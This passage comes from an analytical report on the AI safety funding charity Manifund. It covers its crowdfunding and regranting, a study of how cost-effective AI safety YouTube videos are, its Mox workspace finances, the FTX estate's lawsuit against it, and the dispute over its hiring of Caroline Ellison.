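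On LessWrong, a reader of Chen's post objected that much of the work would have happened anyway, and that few people will work for a payment they might not get. The long wait over the 2024 certificates supports the second point. Chen agreed that a narrower scheme, such as a prize for graduates of one fellowship, was reasonable. For now, Manifund plans to run demonstrations with pretend money, similar to its estimate of a 53-fold return on Timaeus, to convince donors that it can measure impact.

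### Open crowdfunding

Crowdfunding is simpler because it needs no later buyer. Anyone can post a project with a minimum it must raise to go ahead and a larger goal. Donors and regrantors ask questions, give their reasons and pledge money in public. In 2023, people submitted about 150 projects, and about 40 individual donors gave $95,000. Manifund rated the open call 6 out of 10. It turned up projects that the staff would otherwise have missed, but it also brought a steady stream of weak proposals that the staff had to screen.

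Chen spent half of his own regranting budget that year on projects from the open call. One was Neuronpedia, a website for exploring what the internal parts of a language model respond to. It began with $2,500. Another was Lantern Bioworks, a company trying to prevent tooth decay with genetically modified bacteria. Its proposal reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and it raised $40,600 from ten sources. Few proposals get this much attention, but those that do can reach donors who have never heard of Manifund.

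Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers in many countries, appealed for donations in 2025, when its funding was due to end in June. It raised $135,000, of which $100,000 came from Richard Ngo. He wrote that hands-on experimentation was probably the best form of AI safety outreach and that Apart had done it very well. Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, compared Apart with similar training and outreach groups and noted that several of them also struggled to get institutional funding. Donors without regranting budgets gave about $20,000.

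Films about AI safety have been among the most popular projects on the site. The largest sum, $100,000, went to a feature film about humans gradually losing control to AI. Leech gave $97,000 of it and Chen gave the other $3,000. Leech admired the director's earlier work with AI-generated images and vouched for his claim that the work cost less than a tenth as much as ordinary production. In spring 2025, Ryan Kidd and Abramovitch each gave $5,000 to *Making God*, a documentary on AI risk for the general public.

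The crowd therefore supplied little of the money in some of these cases. The eight projects that received the most from regrantors in the 2025 round raised about $1.24 million on Manifund, and other donors gave only about a tenth of that, mostly to Lightcone. Choosing projects by how much regrantors gave them exaggerates the regrantors' share, but the figures still suggest that a large appeal on the site usually needs money from at least one regrantor.

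### What a dollar of AI safety video buys

Chen wanted better evidence about the videos Manifund was funding, and in 2025 he and Abramovitch tried to measure their value. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, counted the minutes people spent watching each channel and multiplied them by three quality factors:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

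The audience factor is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, on a scale where the average video by the AI safety YouTuber Robert Miles scores 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear.

Abramovitch took view counts from YouTube and assumed that people watched a third of each video unless the creator sent him better figures. He then divided the adjusted minutes by the cost. He included unpaid time at a market salary in that cost and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income.

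Good channels came out at 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising an existing video on YouTube would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24 after adjusting for its audience. The best results came from channels that earned money, such as AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips generally did worse.

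These results depend heavily on the quality factors. Abramovitch estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and been watched for 31.6 million minutes, or about 32 minutes per dollar before any adjustment. He rated Miles's audience much higher after several people told him they worked in AI safety partly because of the videos. Their accounts are relevant evidence, but they come from an informal survey, and another rater could reasonably choose a very different number.

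Critics also objected that a single score cannot compare videos with different purposes, such as introducing the subject to newcomers or informing people who already work on it. Viewing time does not measure whether anyone learned anything or acted on it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which makes its own AI videos, thought an hour of viewing could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website. Because that one estimate spans a factor of 100, the exact ranking of channels means little, though the large gap between good channels and paid advertising is more informative.

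Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average results, while a donor needs to know the effect of an additional dollar. Mox nevertheless used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month fellowship for twenty new video creators. That average came from established channels, and newcomers may do much worse. By March 2026, Mox had developed a smaller version, the eight-week Frame Fellowship for eight creators.

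### Loans, matching and a grants database

Manifund has also lent and invested charitable money. By the end of 2023 it had made two loans of $300,000, one to Lightcone, which was temporarily short of cash, and one to Abramovitch's trading firm AltX. Manifund said it earned a good return on both. Lending to a firm run by one of its own regrantors was an unusual risk for a small charity. The money for Lantern was an investment that would turn into shares at a later funding round.

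In 2023, Manifund listed quadratic funding as a possible way to set retroactive payments. Quadratic funding matches donations according to how many people give. The usual formula adds the square roots of a project's donations and squares the result. If ten people give $10 each, the project receives $1,000 in total, while a single gift of $100 receives no match. A donor can cheat by splitting one gift among several accounts.

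Chen hopes that AI will make grantmaking cheaper by reducing the work of valuing projects. Manifund has already used Claude to rank its past regrants, and he suggests using it for the spreadsheets behind future impact estimates. He wants to compare funds first and individual charities later, so that a donor could choose between, say, Longview and AISTOF. An early step is Manifund's *Trace*, a database that collects AI safety grants from public sources and lists funders and recipients separately.

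## Austin Chen's leadership, the FTX lawsuit and the hiring of Caroline Ellison

Chen wants outsiders to be able to check Manifund's work. The charity publishes its grants and the reasons for them, along with its finances, its data and the source code of its website. In forum comments from autumn 2026, he wished Coefficient Giving would likewise publish its internal estimates of what its largest grants achieve. He also thinks well-informed people in AI safety have moved their discussions into private chats and documents, and has argued for posting in public instead.

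Chen usually handles conflicts of interest by disclosing them. When critics objected in 2023 to the budgets he and Weinberg held, he answered that anyone could see the grants. Manifund now uses Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to flag proposals on its site. When Chen praised Pangram on the forum, he mentioned that he had recently invested $10,000 of his own money in the company.

Donors, however, can stay anonymous, as D has. One forum commenter objected that a charity taking a regrant has to rely on Manifund to decide whether the donor is acceptable, and that Manifund accepts more risk than most of the movement and cares little about appearances. Another commenter saw no problem with this. The first commenter has a point, because a charity can't judge the risk to its own reputation without knowing who the donor is.

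Chen also borrows from start-up investing, as in the estimate of a 53-fold return on Timaeus, and often prefers companies to charities. In 2026 Manifund and Mox organised Surplus, a three-month incubator for software start-ups meant to benefit the public. *Find funding fast*, a post recruiting founders for it, argues that Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation have vast sums to give, and that charities can use this money to buy services from companies or invest in them. Chen is less confident about companies in AI safety, where he has found it hard to say which ones are well placed to do the work and knows of investors who are closing down.

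Chen largely controls Manifund. He wrote in a post that, before Ellison joined, the people behind Manifund had been "just me" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*). He has never taken a salary from the charity. A charity's board can normally overrule or dismiss its chief executive, but Chen did not mention his two fellow directors when he announced Ellison's hiring.

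### Mox

In March 2026 Manifund reported that Mox, its San Francisco workspace, had 183 active members, 15 private offices and four floors of a building, and had hosted 377 events in its first year. AI safety fellowships and start-ups work there, and local effective altruism groups meet there. By then Mox had earned about $600,000 and received $800,000 in grants, including $500,000 from Manifund.

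Chen thinks that few organisations in San Francisco serve people who want to give money away, including employees of AI companies, and Mox gives him a place to meet them. In March, Manifund expected Mox to cost $1.5 million in 2026 and earn $1.4 million. In the autumn, Chen put the whole charity's unrestricted assets at about $400,000, enough for three to six months, and mainly blamed Mox for the short runway. His figures imply that the charity was losing roughly $70,000 to $130,000 a month, about as much as Manifund had expected Mox to lose in the whole year.

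The charity held $6 million to $8 million, but most of that was in donors' accounts or belonged to particular projects. A large judgment against the charity would threaten both Mox and the funding platform because they are one legal entity.

### The FTX lawsuit

Besides the $500,000 that set up the charity, the Future Fund invested $1 million in the company, Manifold Markets, in 2022. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate began collecting money to repay its creditors. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, followed the case through the court filings for the crypto news site Protos. The estate sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000. In July 2025 it added the charity as a defendant and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000, probably to include the Future Fund's $1 million investment in the company.

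Chen's public defence is that the $500,000 was a grant for the programme of donations by Manifold traders. He described it the same way in 2024, in the discussion of *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*. The programme ran for about two years and gave most of the grant away. The largest sums went to the charity evaluator GiveWell ($61,000), the LTFF ($38,000) and Rethink Priorities ($27,000). Manifund offered to return what remained, but the case went on.

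Chen's account is a good answer to anyone who thinks Manifund simply kept the money, but it is weaker against the estate's claim. US bankruptcy law often lets an estate recover money that an insolvent business gave away, even from recipients who did nothing wrong, because the business's creditors got nothing in return. Chen also doesn't address the other $1 million, which may be mainly the company's responsibility, although the charity is now a defendant in the same suit.

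Chen pointed to Lightcone, which received about $4.2 million from the Future Fund, returned about $1.7 million and spent perhaps another $600,000 on legal fees. If Manifund settled at the same rate, it would pay about $200,000 on its grant, or half of its unrestricted assets. Repaying the full grant would take more than all of its unrestricted assets. Chen was therefore considering a large personal donation to help resolve the case. He and his wife had about $1.6 million in liquid assets, as well as Manifold shares that he thought were worth much less than their paper value.

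The two sides had not settled when Piancey's article appeared on 15 September 2026. Later that autumn Chen wrote that the litigation might continue for months at least.

### How Ellison came to Manifund

After Alameda and FTX collapsed, Ellison pleaded guilty to fraud, received a two-year sentence and left custody in January 2026. Chen had enjoyed her blog and wanted to meet her, so he invited her to Manifest, a forecasting festival. There she came to his booth and asked about joining his team.

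Ellison began a work trial on 13 July and became full-time on 10 August. During those weeks she published posts and helped Manifund's users under the name "Carol". Chen revealed her identity on 11 September.

Chen gave several reasons for the hire in the announcement he wrote with Carol. Manifund needed capable people, and Ellison knew about finance and managing systems. She had already built a tool for reconciling the charity's records, which found several wrongly recorded transactions worth five or six figures. Chen also felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund. It had paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism and the conference where he met his wife, and Manifund had copied much of its approach. He wrote that FTX had done wrong and that its collapse had harmed its users, including him. But he believed in redemption, and Ellison had admitted her faults, worked to repay creditors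 and served her sentence.

Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and completely understood why people might not want to work with her. She was grateful to Chen for judging her on her current work. She had not wanted a public announcement during her trial period because Manifund might have let her go a month later. Once she had accepted a permanent job, she wanted to be open about it.

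Chen apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a "minor deception". He still thought using it was the right decision, since famous people often work under other names, but admitted that Manifund had compromised on transparency. In a later forum reply, he said that a pledge to donate to Ellison for her blogging had been partly a joke and "a bit of misdirection". Neither of them had meant her to take the money.

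Ellison's explanation is reasonable for the trial period, but the secrecy lasted a month after she became full-time. During that month, people who used Manifund could not know that someone recently convicted of financial fraud was helping to check its transactions, and some would have wanted to. This was a more serious lapse for Manifund than it would have been for most charities, because Chen often relies on disclosure when people question his decisions.

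### The case against the hire

The writer Cate Hall, commenting on the announcement, said the decision showed "truly terrible judgment". She expected it to damage the reputations of Manifund and other effective altruism organisations.

Another commenter thought that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and that liking Ellison's writing or owing a debt to FTX was not a business reason to hire her. The commenter said the reconciliation tool was the least one should expect from anyone in that job, especially now that AI can write much of the code, and asked whether Manifund had advertised the position or considered anyone else.

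Chen replied on the forum that his debt to the Future Fund explained only why he was willing to consider someone so unpopular. He had hired her because Manifund was short of staff, after an interview and a work trial. That partly answers the objection, since a month of work is better evidence of ability than most employers get, but it doesn't show who else might have applied.

The most consequential criticism came from Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He had led the American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA, through the FTX crisis. He said the movement's core institutions had lost tens of millions of dollars and years of work because they trusted Ellison and her colleagues. He too believed in second chances, and had once briefly managed a criminal justice reform programme. But he thought people who had harmed a community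 had to earn back its trust, and that Ellison had moved far too quickly from prison to a role with influence over finances and philanthropy.

Robinson also objected to Ellison working in finance. He wrote that a recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify anyone from a finance job at CEA, even if nobody outside ever heard about it. He called the hire a "unilateral call" by two people that had reduced the trust many others shared. He thought Ellison should have known that taking the job would cause harm, so he doubted that she was on course to regain trust soon. CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform in its programmes, including recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future.

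Robinson's argument is hard to answer because it allows for redemption and still counts against hiring Ellison for this job. Chen responded in the announcement that he and Ellison would be "extremely motivated" not to repeat FTX's mistakes. They probably are, but motivation does not replace financial controls, and an organisation with two full-time staff can hardly separate the people who handle money from the people who check it. Manifund's open code and records help somewhat, since anyone can inspect Ellison's changes to the website, for example. But the public cannot compare the published records with the bank account, so an independent accountant would be more reassuring than a public database.

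Piancey accepted that there is nothing wrong with hiring a reformed criminal. He thought the bigger problem was that Chen was hiring someone from FTX's inner circle, out of a sense of debt, while fighting FTX's creditors over money. Praising Ellison for helping to repay creditors while opposing their estate in court is somewhat awkward, though Manifund offered to hand over what was left of the grant.

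### Chen's replies and what followed

Chen told Robinson that CEA's actions were "entirely reasonable", apologised for making its work harder and hoped to regain its trust. He added that Manifund was a minor part of effective altruism, roughly estimating that it moved about $10 million in a year when the whole movement moved $1 billion to $10 billion. He had not expected people to see the hire as representing everyone else.

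Those figures are relevant to how much money was at risk, but bad publicity does not depend on an organisation's budget. On 23 November the socialist magazine Jacobin published an essay titled *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), which opens with a photograph of Ellison leaving court and a caption about her job at Manifund. Hall had predicted this sort of damage to other organisations.

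A forum user compared the hire with Chen's earlier decision to invite Richard Hanania, a conservative commentator whose past writing on race had made the invitation controversial, to Manifest. Chen felt "somewhat vindicated" about inviting him because Hanania had since supported causes such as shrimp welfare, condemned racism and criticised President Trump, though Chen still found some of his posts distasteful. The comparison does little to support Chen's judgment, because Hanania's later views do not show that inviting him was wise at the time, and speaking at a festival does not give someone access to other people's money.

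Other critics were willing to work with Manifund again on certain terms. One wrote a long forum post about the lawsuit. Chen took the post to mean that Manifund should return the full $500,000 even if the estate would settle for less. Chen found that unintuitive, but he was open to one of the post's options if it let Manifund work with Ellison in a role the community endorsed. He worried that most people would still stay away after a full repayment, and he set up a poll to find out.

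On 12 September, a day after the announcement and before CEA's decision was reported, Chen wrote on X that this "might be lights out for Manifund", according to Toon. Manifund relies mainly on its 5% fee and has never had a grant from Coefficient Giving, so its income would soon fall if large donors left.

As of late November 2026, that had not visibly happened. Ellison was still on the staff, and regranting had continued at the same pace since July, although roughly half of that period came before the announcement. After Robinson's statement, Chen was still inviting people to the Big Tent, an event at Mox planned for 20 and 21 November.

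Mox also found new money. In a forum comment written after the hire became public, Chen thanked funders for $813,000, more than twice his estimate of the charity's unrestricted assets. He did not name the funders there, but he linked to an application that Mox had sent three months earlier to Lightcone Commons, a new funder. *Lightcone Commons* announced the fund on LessWrong, where one reader hoped that it would make funding depend more on impact and less on public relations. If the money came from that fund, it would be weak evidence that funders had accepted the hire, because Mox may have applied before anyone outside Manifund knew who Carol was.
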